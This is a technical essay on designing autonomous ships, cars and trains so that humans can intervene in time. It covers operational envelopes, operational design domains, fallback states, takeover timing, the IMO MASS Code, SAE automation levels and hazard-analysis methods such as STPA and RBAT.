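# Keeping humans in the loop in autonomous transport: operational envelopes, critical scenarios and sensor failure

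## The design problem and its terms

Autonomous transport covers ships, cars, trains and aircraft in which software does some or all of the work of a captain, driver or pilot. Designers build nearly all of these systems for particular waters, roads, weather and traffic. When those conditions end or a sensor fails, most systems still need a person to step in. The design problem is to make sure that this person can do what is needed in the time available.

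On 28 November 2023, several cars crashed in blinding sun glare on a highway in Rimrock, Arizona. A 71-year-old woman got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around them, and a Tesla Model Y struck her at high speed and killed her, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. ABC 17 News put the time at just after 5 p.m., when the sun is close to the horizon at that time of year. The car was running Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. The driver was the backup for those cameras, but he was presumably looking into the same sun. In a witness statement that Carscoops printed, he wrote that by the time he saw the stopped cars, "I had no place to go to avoid them." The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating this crash and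 eight others. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concluded that the system either failed to detect that conditions had impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

An automated vehicle repeats the same cycle continuously. Sensors measure the surroundings. Software turns the measurements into a list of objects, with a type, position and speed for each, and estimates where each will go next. A planning program picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking, or into rudder and engine commands on a ship. An error in one step affects the steps after it. If glare hides a stopped car from the sensors, the planner computes a path straight through it, even if every later step works correctly.

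The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, divides the cycle into four steps in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (MASS Code, 2026): acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and implementing the action. A person or a program may carry out or supervise these steps. A human "in charge" of a ship may therefore do no more than approve a decision that software has prepared from data that software has filtered.

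Four kinds of sensor supply most of the information:

| Sensor | What it measures | What it contributes | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light | Colour and fine detail, including signs, signals and lane markings | Glare, darkness, fog, dirt on the lens |
| Radar | Echoes of radio waves | Distance and relative speed, in darkness and through most fog | Coarse picture; stationary objects are hard to tell from background clutter |
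| Lidar | Echoes of laser pulses | A precise three-dimensional outline of nearby objects, day or night | Snow, fog and heavy rain scatter the light |
| Satellite positioning | Timing of satellite signals | The vehicle's own position on a map | No information about nearby objects; open to blocking and false signals |

*US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* (ABC News, 2024) noted that nearly all companies other than Tesla that work on autonomous vehicles add radar and laser sensors to their cameras, to cope with darkness and poor visibility. But more sensors help only if the same weather does not impair all of them at once. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems* (Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, 2021) reported that snow, heavy rain, fog, roadside vegetation and lamp posts all caused trouble for the sensors when Norwegian operators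 ran self-driving shuttle buses on public roads.

### Terms for conditions and failures

The *operational envelope* is the set of conditions that a whole transport system is designed to handle, including which tasks fall to people and which to automation. The *operational design domain* (ODD), a narrower term from road standards, covers the conditions under which one automated system or function works as intended. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, argued that ships need the wider concept because most autonomous ships will share control between people and software, and an ODD leaves out the human's responsibilities. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, had already proposed the envelope as the basis for assigning tasks, designing the interface and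 testing the result.

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship loses one of its two radars. Its collision-avoidance function may now be outside its ODD. If the ship can slow down, hand the lookout to someone ashore and stay within the envelope, it is in a *degraded state*, meaning that a function has lost capability but the system as a whole is still operating as planned. If it cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a *fallback state* planned in advance by the designers, such as stopping and holding position until an operator takes control. Road standards call this a minimal risk condition. The word "minimal" is apt because, as Rødseth and colleagues point out, a ship at sea with a stopped engine may have no fully safe condition available. A vessel that has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state is in what the IMO code calls an *unsafe state*.

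That code's definitions distinguish degraded states from fallback states, but its chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps operating at reduced performance, which sounds much more like a degraded state. Anyone using the code will need to check which meaning applies in each passage.

A *critical scenario* is a sequence of events that could cause harm unless something or someone responds correctly in time. One example combines low sun, a queue of crashed cars and a pedestrian in the road. A *silent failure* occurs when a sensor supplies wrong but plausible data and no alert follows. False satellite signals can cause this kind of failure. Hoem and colleagues cite a case in which an Iranian unit landed a US drone by altering its GPS data. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event disables several sensors or vehicles at once. Glare, for example, can disable every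 forward-facing camera on a car and on the cars behind it. Duplicate sensors of the same type offer little protection against such failures, so under the IMO code designers are expected to plan for foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once, as well as for single failures.

### Terms for the person and the time available

A *takeover request* is an alert asking a person to assume control or make a decision. Rødseth and colleagues define two times for a given scenario. The *response deadline*, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the situation safe without help. The *maximum response time*, T_MR, is the longest time the person needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. A handover is safe only if T_DL is greater than T_MR. The IMO code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" but gives no figure, so a designer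 needs something like these two quantities to check whether the time is ample.

*Situational awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A person can be at the controls and physically able to use them but still lack situational awareness.

A *remote operator* supervises, advises or controls a vehicle from a distance. In *remote assistance*, the operator answers queries from the vehicle, for instance by confirming that it may pass an obstruction, and the vehicle keeps control. In *remote driving*, the operator steers and brakes. Remote driving demands far more of the communication link, because the vehicle has to respond to each command with little delay. The MASS Code defines remote operation but does not distinguish between the two.

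### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

A person is in the loop when they receive information and can influence what happens next as part of the control process, like a driver with both hands on the wheel. A person on the loop supervises the automation and intervenes when necessary. A person out of the loop neither controls nor supervises, although the system may still call on them.

These terms describe a person's role, which can differ from their actual state. Full Self-Driving requires a supervising driver, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raised the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. A supervisor in that position is out of the loop in practice, even though the manual defines their role as on the loop.

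For cars, the usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body:

- Level 0, no driving automation: the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system controls either steering or speed.
- Level 2, partial driving automation: the system controls both, and the driver supervises constantly.
- Level 3, conditional driving automation: the system drives within its ODD. The driver may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request.
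- Level 4, high driving automation: the system drives within its ODD and can reach a minimal risk condition without a driver's help.
- Level 5, full driving automation: the system does the same wherever a human could drive.

The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels on one journey. Summaries of the scale vary: the simplified table from Hoem and colleagues has a human monitoring all the time at level 3, a duty that the standard places at level 2. Rødseth (2022) observed in *Who will be first* that the levels do not define exactly when the driver needs to take over, except at level 5, where the driver never needs to. This gap matters a good deal for design.

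Railways use four grades of automation (GoA):

- GoA1: a driver in the cabin runs the train.
- GoA2: the system controls the train's movements, and a driver in the cabin watches and stops it in a hazardous situation.
- GoA3: the cabin has no driver, but staff are on board.
- GoA4: the train runs with no operating staff on board.

The rail grades show where the staff are, which affects response time. Singapore introduced unattended metro trains in 2003 and monitored them from a control centre. By 2018, most of those trains had staff on board again. Hoem and colleagues attribute this to reliability. A driver on board can assess a fault at once, whereas a driver for an unattended train must first get to it, which adds to T_MR.

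Car developers have concentrated on driving with no human in the loop, while the maritime industry largely expects to keep one. Rødseth and colleagues give three reasons for this difference. A large ship costs so much, and can do so much damage, that a staffed control centre is worth paying for. Most merchant ships move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, which gives an operator time to understand a problem. And software cannot reliably predict what a human at the helm of another ship will do in a complicated encounter. The argument about time is much weaker in a crowded harbour approach, where the argument about prediction is strongest.

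### The design rule

Hoem and colleagues propose that designers first define the operational envelope and the critical scenarios, including sensor failures. Designers then specify how the surroundings can mitigate each scenario, through control infrastructure or other automated vehicles nearby. If a scenario still needs human intervention, the design should support that intervention within the existing limits of human ability. Specifically, it should support what Hoem and colleagues call sensemaking, the continuous interpretation of cues by which people build situational awareness together.

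The order matters because the human enters the analysis before the technology is finished, and only for scenarios that someone has written down. An unstated implication of the rule is that if no amount of support would let a person cope with a scenario, the designer has to assign it to the automation or the infrastructure, or shrink the envelope to exclude it.

The group reached the rule by reviewing projects at sea, in the air, on rail and on road. They asked about the main safety and security challenges, what each mode could learn from the others, and which technical, human and organisational measures would help. They found that the ship projects had plenty of technology but had done little to prepare for using it. A small-scale version of an autonomous passenger ferry in Trondheim had run into the harbour after its positioning system dropped out. At the start of 2021, the project still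 had no established plan for who should operate the ferry or how to intervene in an emergency. None of the ship projects under review had built a remote control centre or planned its operation in detail.

According to US figures, large drones had 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one for crewed aircraft. Poor attention to human factors, such as badly designed ground stations, was among the leading causes. Commercial aviation was a better model because it had automated simple tasks step by step, learned from small incidents and kept strict control over operating conditions.

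Rail had the most restricted envelope and, apparently, the best record. Unattended metros run mostly underground, with little or no other traffic and barriers at the platforms, and the reviewers found no reported accidents. A hospital in Trondheim had used automated carts since 2006. The carts follow fixed routes at around 2 km/h, yet the hospital recorded 100 to 130 minor incidents a year and kept an operator on duty to intervene or walk to the spot. If slow carts on fixed routes need an operator, it is hard to see how designers of ships or robotaxis could leave the operator's role until later.

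Yet many projects were doing that. The reviewers mainly criticise developers for trying to automate as much as possible and assuming that people will, and can, monitor the result. Developers then consider how to keep humans in the loop only once the limits of the technology are known, and the human becomes what the reviewers call an "adapting back-up". By that stage the interface, the staffing and the infrastructure are expensive to change.

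The evidence is qualitative. Hoem and colleagues acknowledge that statistical evidence on accident probabilities is lacking, that the metro record needs proper normalisation, and that most of the ship projects had hardly operated. They drew on incident reports and project experience, without comparing projects that followed the recommended order with projects that did not. The review makes a good case that late attention to the human causes trouble, but it does not measure how much safer the recommended order would make a system or give limits, in seconds or number of vehicles, for what a person can manage.

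### The standing of the MASS Code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code for autonomous ships at its 111th session, held from 13 to 22 May 2026 (IMO, 2026), and the Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires a clearly defined envelope, fallback states and a human master who is responsible for the ship at all times, whether on board or not. The Code is non-mandatory and applies only to cargo ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the size threshold as 500 gross tonnage, though the adopting resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

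A binding version is supposed to follow an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the voluntary one works. IMO plans to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, but these dates may slip. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations thought the dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target. It also ran out of time to discuss a framework for the experience-building phase, and the committee left that to its next session.

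As of 5 December 2026, that session has not met. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists its dates as 14 to 18 December. The draft agenda for its working group includes the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. Meanwhile, national authorities decide how far to apply the Code to the ships they approve, and the Code does not cover passenger ferries like the one in Trondheim.

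## Defining the operational envelope

An operational envelope is a set of tables that designers can build in four steps: list the conditions in which the system may operate, set a measurable limit for each, divide the operation into use cases, and assign every function in each use case to a person, to automation or to both.

### Conditions and limits

External conditions describe the surroundings, including weather, daylight, water depth, the shape of the waterway, traffic and the quality of the communication link. Internal conditions describe the vehicle itself, including which sensors work, the state of the engines and the ship's stability. The internal conditions are easy to forget. Rødseth and colleagues reviewed guidelines from the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and certify them. Several of the guidelines did not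 explicitly cover how a ship's functions allow for the condition of its own systems. The reviewers thought every approval should include this information, because losing a sensor can change what a function can do.

Each condition then needs a limit that someone can check. The template annexed to IMO's MASS Code suggests limits on wind speed, sea state, visibility, water depth and current, and on the communication link's coverage, delay and bandwidth. For traffic, it suggests a cap such as no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles. The designer has to supply the X, but the cap specifies what to count, the maximum number and the area. Engineers could disagree about what counts as "light traffic". For road vehicles, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) also calls for objective boundaries.

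The limit for one condition can depend on the value of another, which a simple list of limits does not show. Separate caps of 12 metres per second for wind and two metres for waves permit both extremes at once, even if the designers only tested them separately. WMG, an engineering research group at the University of Warwick, raised the same issue for road vehicles in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposed amendment to guidance on automated driving. The group noted that dependencies exist between the values of conditions as well as between the conditions themselves. ISO 34503 allows conditional statements to express these dependencies. For example, a designer could permit two-metre waves in general but only one-metre waves when the wind exceeds 10 metres per second.

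### Use cases and functions

A use case is a type of operation together with the conditions in which the vehicle performs it, such as transit through sheltered water. Legs of a voyage with the same demands belong in the same use case, even if they are in different places.

For each use case, the designer lists the functions that a person or system has to perform. Navigation gets most of the attention, but a ship also has to generate power, stay stable, detect fire and flooding, handle cargo and moor. *Implementing operational envelopes for improved resilience of autonomous maritime transport* reports that trained crew now carry out the safety functions on board passenger ferries, and that developers have published few concrete suggestions for replacing them. The chapter headings in part III of the MASS Code make a reasonable checklist, covering navigation, connectivity, remote operations,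 stability and watertightness, fire, search and rescue, cargo, anchoring and mooring, and machinery.

The last step is to assign each function. Fjørtoft and Rødseth divide the envelope into three regions. In the first, the automation handles every situation without help. In the second, a human operator supervises or does the work. In the third, the automation tries first, and the operator intervenes if it fails to find a safe solution. Fjørtoft and Rødseth expect this shared arrangement where designers use artificial intelligence without knowing whether it can solve every case. This region is the hardest to staff, because nobody can tell in advance which cases will need the operator.

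Fjørtoft and Rødseth also pair each state with the events that can occur in it, including anticipated failures. A designer who lists "open water, two radars working" as a state therefore also has to write down what happens when one radar stops.

The automation also needs a margin, because if it runs unsupervised right up to the edge of its ODD, a person has to be ready the instant it crosses. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) therefore confines unsupervised operation to a smaller region inside the ODD, called the constrained autonomy domain. Within it, the automation can alert the operator early enough that T_DL exceeds T_MR. Between that region and the edge of the ODD, the automation may keep steering, but the operator has to pay attention. Outside the ODD but still inside the envelope, the operator is in control.

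### The formal model

Rødseth and colleagues express all this in the notation of sets. A state, written c, is a list of current values, for instance a wind of 9 metres per second, four ships within six nautical miles, two radars working and engines normal. The state space O is the set of all states in which the system may operate. Each use case covers a set of states U_i, and the envelope's state space is their union:

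O = U_1 ∪ U_2 ∪ … ∪ U_n

A state is inside the envelope if at least one use case covers it, and outside otherwise.

Next come the function mappings. M_jk is a region of states in which one particular arrangement applies to function j. Navigation by automation in normal traffic is one mapping, and navigation by an operator in dense traffic is another. The mappings for each function have to meet two requirements. The first is coverage:

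M_j1 ∪ M_j2 ∪ … = O, for every function j

Together, the regions for a function fill the whole envelope, so there is no state in which nobody has been given the job. "Inactive" counts as an arrangement, which is how cargo handling can have a mapping while the ship is at sea. The second requirement is that the regions do not overlap:

M_jk ∩ M_jl = ∅, whenever k and l differ

The symbol ∅ means the empty set. No state belongs to two regions for the same function, so a person and a program can never both have reason to believe the other is in control. When both requirements are met, every function has exactly one controller in every state.

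The published version of the second formula is slightly wrong. It requires the intersection of all the regions for a function to be empty. With three regions, two could then overlap as long as the third stayed clear of them, and a function with a single region would always fail the condition. The accompanying text makes clear that every pair of regions was meant to be separate, as written above.

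Even with separate regions, control could pass back and forth every few minutes if traffic hovers around the limit. To prevent this, a designer might have the operator take over at eight ships and return control to the automation only when traffic falls to five. Between those thresholds, whoever already has control keeps it, so c must include the current controller.

The model also defines a response deadline (T_DL) for the whole ship, which in a given state is the shortest of its functions' deadlines. A ship that can navigate unaided for 20 minutes but manage its power supply for only two has a T_DL of two minutes.

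The main practical benefit is a test for approving a new route. Suppose the approved envelope O consists of use cases U_i, and the new operation O′ consists of use cases U′_j. Then:

if every U′_j ⊆ some U_i, then O′ ⊆ O

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". If each new use case fits entirely inside an approved one, the new operation fits inside the approved envelope, and every state in it already has a verified assignment of tasks. The designer checks this by comparing ranges. For example, an approved use case that allows two-metre waves in daylight contains a new one with 1.5-metre waves in daylight, but not the same transit at night.

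A new use case can fail this test and still be acceptable. If one approved use case covers up to five nearby ships and another covers six to ten, a new use case with three to eight ships does not fit within either one, although the two together may cover it. The designer can split the new use case at the boundary and test each part separately.

### A round trip from Orkanger to Trondheim

Rødseth and colleagues demonstrate the method on a cargo route between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. They divide the round trip into 20 legs and port operations, ten in each direction. Many of these have the same requirements, so six use cases cover all 20. Variables such as under-keel clearance, traffic density, cargo volume, speed and stability during loading define each use case.

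The example has three functions: energy production, cargo handling and navigation. Mapping each function separately in each use case would require 18 mappings, but eight are enough. Energy production needs only one because the same arrangement applies throughout, while cargo handling has three and navigation has four. A navigation mapping can split a use case or cover more than one. Sheltered transit is a single use case, but in dense traffic it falls under the same operator-controlled mapping as navigation in port. Berthing and unberthing share another operator-controlled mapping, which includes the mooring and charging systems. The authors acknowledge that a real ship would need more functions.

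Sensor failure does not appear in this example, but the model has room for it. Assume that the ship carries two radars and loses one. The navigation assignments might then look like this, with hypothetical entries for the states with one radar:

| Situation | Radars working | Who navigates |
|---|---|---|
| Sheltered transit, normal traffic | Two | Automation, with an operator on call |
| Sheltered transit, dense traffic | Two | Operator, assisted by automation |
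| Navigation in port | Two | Operator, assisted by automation |
| Sheltered transit, normal traffic | One | Operator, at reduced speed and only in good visibility |
| Dense traffic or port | One | Nobody yet |

If the original use cases assumed two working radars, losing one would immediately take the ship outside its envelope and force it into a fallback state, even on a clear day in an empty fjord. To avoid this, the designer extends the sheltered-transit use case to include states with one working radar, under tighter limits on speed and visibility.

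Every function then needs an assignment for the new states. Energy production does not depend on radar, so its mapping extends to them. Cargo handling remains inactive during transit. Navigation passes from the automation to the operator, and the automation's mapping now explicitly requires both radars to work. The total stays at eight if the operator can work exactly as in dense traffic, but the reduced speed probably requires a ninth.

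The entry for ports shows a problem that would be easy to miss in a written description. The ship can lose a radar halfway down the fjord and continue in a degraded state, but it has no permitted way to enter the harbour at the end. The designer could arrange for a pilot to board, use data from a radar on shore, or test whether an operator can bring the ship in with one radar. Each option enlarges the envelope to include states that nobody has approved, so the new envelope fails the subset test and the additions need their own approval.

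### How the road and ship standards compare

Road designers take the term "operational design domain" (ODD) from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). An ODD can be very narrow. A vocabulary entry headed *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that works only on access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and on well-maintained roads.

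ISO 34503 organises an ODD under three headings. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions and bridges. Environmental conditions include weather, light, airborne particles and connectivity. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard also distinguishes the ODD, which describes the product, from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions where a company intends to run the vehicle. If conditions there can fall outside the ODD, the company needs additional safety measures. The standard is inconsistent about which is usually larger. One passage describes the target domain as often larger, while another expects the ODD to contain it.

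For ships, sections 8.1 to 8.3 of IMO's code connect three levels of description. The broadest is the *concept of operations*, a document covering the ship, its systems, any control centre and the role of people. It is the basis for approval, and the company must re-evaluate it after changes to hardware, software, operations or management. The envelope for the whole ship falls within the concept of operations, and the ODDs of individual systems and functions fall within that envelope.

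| Description | Applies to | Geographic area | Component failure | Division of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope in Rødseth and colleagues | Whole ship system | Fairway conditions, but no named area | Included as an internal state | Included |
| ODD in ISO 34503 | One automated driving system | Included | Only in an optional annex | Left out |
| Envelope in IMO's code | Whole ship | Included | Foreseeable degraded states | Included |
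| ODD in IMO's code | One system or function | Included | Included | Extent of human interaction |

Rødseth and colleagues define the operational envelope by depth, traffic and weather rather than by a named area, so that a ship's approval covers any waterway with the same conditions. Five of the six guidelines they reviewed required a named area, with Bureau Veritas as the exception. Under that requirement, a ship approved for one fjord might need a costly new approval for another with the same conditions.

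The difference from the MASS Code is smaller than it first appears. The Code includes the geographic area in an envelope, but its template describes geography largely through measurable properties such as radio coverage and ship density. Under the Code, a company that changes its concept of operations repeats only the affected part of the risk assessment, which would allow something like the subset test. However, a ship's certificate lapses if the ship transfers to another country's flag, whatever its envelope contains.

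It is still useful to name the place, because approval for a particular fjord covers its peculiarities, including conditions that nobody thought to list. A bridge might produce false radar echoes, or local boats might habitually cut across the channel. The original trials would have exposed the system to both. The subset test compares only the listed variables, so a second fjord could pass it despite having different peculiarities. A sensible compromise would be to use the test to decide how much of the old evidence still applies, then run a shorter trial on the new route.

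The Code is ambiguous about component failure. It includes internal events such as component failure in an ODD, and says the design documents should list foreseeable malfunctions with their degraded states. But it also treats a system's departure from its ODD as a degraded state. A navigation system that has lost one radar could therefore be inside its ODD, because the designer listed that failure, or outside it, because its state is degraded. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by listing separately, for each system, the failures after which it may continue unaided and those after which it may no longer operate.

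### Missing conditions, unmeasurable limits and the right size

No known method proves that the list of conditions is complete. Rødseth and colleagues describe completeness as still under research. They expect a standard structure to help, and propose the Unified Modeling Language, a set of diagrams that software engineers use to describe systems. Templates catch common omissions, but they cannot supply a condition that nobody has recognised. ISO 34503 states that no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything in the place where the vehicle operates.

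ISO's remedy is for the vehicle to perform a fallback manoeuvre when it leaves its ODD. This works for listed conditions, but an unlisted condition has no limit and probably no sensor to detect it, so the system would still classify itself as inside its ODD and continue operating. The formal model has the same weakness. It can show that every state in O has an assignment, but not that c contains the right variables.

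WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a companion proposal, pointed out that an operational design domain (ODD) does not define traffic behaviour. Ten ships produce the same traffic density whether or not they follow the rules. Rødseth and colleagues also use density as a variable, although they consider other helmsmen's behaviour one of the main reasons to keep a human operator.

Other conditions are on the list but difficult to measure from the vehicle. Under IMO's code, each automated system should detect whether it is inside its ODD, so every limit must be measurable. For the cap on ships within six nautical miles, the easiest way to count ships is through the automatic identification system, a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity and position. IMO requires it on all passenger ships, ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages and cargo ships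 of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages. Many leisure and small fishing boats are not covered, so a crowded bay on a summer weekend could appear almost empty. ISO 34503 does not help, because its scope excludes monitoring requirements.

Sometimes a designer can substitute a quantity that is easier to measure. In the Rimrock crash, glare impaired the cameras, which were the car's only means of detecting the road ahead. A car can calculate the sun's height and direction from its clock and position. A limit based on that calculation would stop the system unnecessarily on some cloudy evenings, but it would not depend on the impaired cameras. If no substitute exists, the designer can take the measurement from shore or assign the judgement to a person. If neither is possible, the designer needs to remove the condition from the envelope.

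The envelope also has to be large enough to be useful. A feature restricted to slow freeway traffic in fair weather is easier to test, but an ordinary commute would cross its boundary several times, with a handover each time. According to *Learning to Swim*, the B0 | BZERO project aims for a ship's bridge that can go unwatched for eight hours while the crew remain on board. Such a bridge would be of little use on a route where visibility usually drops below the limit after two hours. Before building anything, designers can compare past weather and traffic records with the proposed limits and count how often the ship would have left its envelope.

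Widening the limits reduces the number of handovers but makes the system harder to verify. Ten conditions with three bands each produce 59,049 combinations, and each additional sensor that may have failed doubles the number. Use cases make this manageable by grouping many states together, on the assumption that the system behaves similarly in all of them. This assumption is weakest near the limits, where several conditions may be at their worst together, so those are the states to test first.

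Regulators also do not test every combination. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. At the March session recorded in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough). This is a realistic response to an incomplete list of conditions, provided that the monitoring leads manufacturers to add those they missed.

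### The dispute over levels of autonomy

Rødseth and Wennersberg think it is a mistake to describe a ship with a single number, although many people would prefer that to several pages of tables. In their view, a given function in given conditions is either autonomous or not, and it is autonomous when people can trust the automation to do the job without attention or help.

They illustrate this with an ordinary autopilot. In open water with no obstacles for a long distance ahead, the autopilot is autonomous, because the officer can safely leave it alone. Among obstacles it is only automatic, because the officer has to keep judging whether it is still safe. If engineers connect it to an anti-collision radar that raises the alarm early enough, it becomes autonomous there too. The steering function is the same in all three cases, so the officer could not use an autonomy level assigned to the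 autopilot to decide whether to stay on the bridge.

Rødseth and Wennersberg also object that the existing scales measure different things. IMO's four degrees, which it used when reviewing its regulations, combine the amount of automation with the crew's location. Lloyd's Register's seven levels and DNV's five levels for navigation describe the relationship between operator and automation. Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that the crew's location affects only its response time. They replace levels with three modes: the operator is in control and must be able to act immediately, the operator is in control but may step away briefly, or the automation is in control and will alert the operator in time.

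Some of the disagreement is about words. The two authors had used four degrees of automation and four degrees of human control in their 2021 paper with Nordahl, and the three modes are still a classification. The main difference is that a mode describes a function at a particular moment, whereas people usually attach a level to a product. The yes-or-no answer also hides a judgement about reliability. An alarm that comes in time in 99 per cent of cases is less trustworthy than one that does so in 99.99 per cent, and someone has to decide which is good enough.

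There is a strong practical case for levels, at least on the road, because they make the driver's role clear. The 2018 edition of SAE International's taxonomy excludes active safety systems, such as emergency braking, from driving automation because a momentary intervention does not change that role. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits the standard with initially giving the field a common terminology and, over time, incorporating human roles. For ships, *Learning to Swim* calls the IMO's levels the most general and applicable of the available schemes.

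In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) examined how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels. They confirmed the value of a shared vocabulary but found that it serves people outside engineering poorly. The standard describes its levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names, not a ranking, but people still read them as a ranking. They cite a survey in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first level 3 car reached the European market.

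Even so, they concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to find. Earlier researchers had tested alternative names and found no satisfactory ones for levels 2, 3 and 4, where a driver most needs to know who is responsible. The study's new evidence is limited to a three-hour workshop with seven experts and a selection of media reports and owners' manuals. It supports the view that levels are both useful and confusing, but it cannot show how often the confusion leads to misuse.

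A level is too coarse to replace the envelope in design work. Two level 3 cars could have ODDs with no conditions in common, one limited to slow motorway traffic by day and the other to empty roads at night. The level is more useful as a label for the kind of specification to expect. ISO 34503 uses it this way. The standard applies mainly to level 3 and 4 systems, and the manufacturer still has to write out the conditions for each one.

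## Choosing the critical scenarios

An operational envelope can contain tens of thousands of combinations of conditions, too many to plan a response to each. Designers need a list that includes the situations most likely to hurt someone but is short enough to work through entry by entry.

A useful scenario description names the use case, the function that goes wrong, how it goes wrong and what the vehicle could hit at that moment. "The ferry loses its lidar" describes only a failure. Adding that this happens in fog, halfway across the channel, as a kayak crosses makes it a scenario, because a designer can then work out a good response and how much time there is for it.

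Six methods and standards help designers to find such entries:

| Method | Starts from | Finds well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard analysis | An early concept and expert knowledge | Obvious hazards, while the design is still cheap to change | Timing and interactions between systems |
| RBAT | Each function, with a set of guidewords | Functions nobody had considered, and safeguards that share a weakness | Incidents involving several vessels |
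| STPA | Commands and feedback between people, software and machinery | Unsafe interactions in which no part has failed | Which scenarios matter most |
| ISO 21448 | The limits of sensors and software | Conditions that defeat a system in full working order | Broken components, which a separate standard covers |
| ISO 34502 | Perception, traffic and vehicle control | Gaps in a list of road scenarios | Work in the control room |
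| CRIOP | One incident, step by step | Missing information and impossible tasks for operators | Incidents that nobody brings to the meeting |

### From functions to a first list

In a preliminary hazard analysis, designers and people who know the area list what could go wrong, with likely causes and safeguards. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology did this for a ferry it was designing to carry up to 12 passengers in Trondheim. *Preliminary hazard analysis of a small harbor passenger ferry* (2019) lists the main hazards as software failure, loss of communication, traffic in the channel (especially kayaks), the handling and monitoring of passengers, and the weather. Knowing about the kayaks early helps designers choose sensors, but "software failure" is too broad to design a response to.

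The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) from the classification society DNV to help national authorities assess early designs. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) applies eight guidewords to every function. A control action may be absent, unnecessary or unfit for its purpose. It may come at the wrong time or in the wrong amount, stop too soon, last too long, or have no effect because the receiving system rejects it. Each of these failures can have six kinds of cause, from random hardware failure to sabotage, which makes 48 combinations per function. A ship with 20 functions would have 960 combinations, without accounting for where it sails.

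Analysts can drop most of these combinations, either because they have no effect on safety or because they duplicate another scenario. A braking command that stops too soon, for instance, often has the same result as one that never came. Hardware faults and design errors can usually share a scenario too. For each remaining scenario, the analysts pick the phase of the voyage in which the worst outcome is most likely. They also note why they dropped the other scenarios, so that a reviewer can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

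The analysts also need to know what the vessel is likely to meet. *A method to identify and rank objects and hazardous interactions* (Bolbot et al., 2022) ranks objects by how often an autonomous ship would encounter them and how bad a collision could be. Small ships ranked as the most critical. The method also identified objects missing from automatic identification system data.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

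In 2017, Waymo's self-driving cars had 21 reported accidents, and in 19 of them another vehicle hit the car from behind at a junction with traffic lights. Hoem and colleagues attribute this to drivers who misread the cars' behaviour, for example by expecting them to drive through a yellow light, so checking the cars for broken components would not have revealed the cause.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers accidents of this kind as well as component failures. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the method in four steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions and then works out how each could occur. A control action is a command, such as "stop", and can be unsafe if the controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time,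 or ends it too soon or too late.

ISO 21448 addresses a similar problem in road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when every component works as built but a function is not good enough for the situation. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that exposes such a weakness, like the low sun at Rimrock. A German study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), examined whether STPA could find triggering conditions systematically. Although the study considered only one hazard, linked to death or injury, STPA generated many scenarios because it separates several types of cause. The study also found that the results depend heavily on the third step, because an analyst who overlooks an unsafe control action there will not look for its causes.

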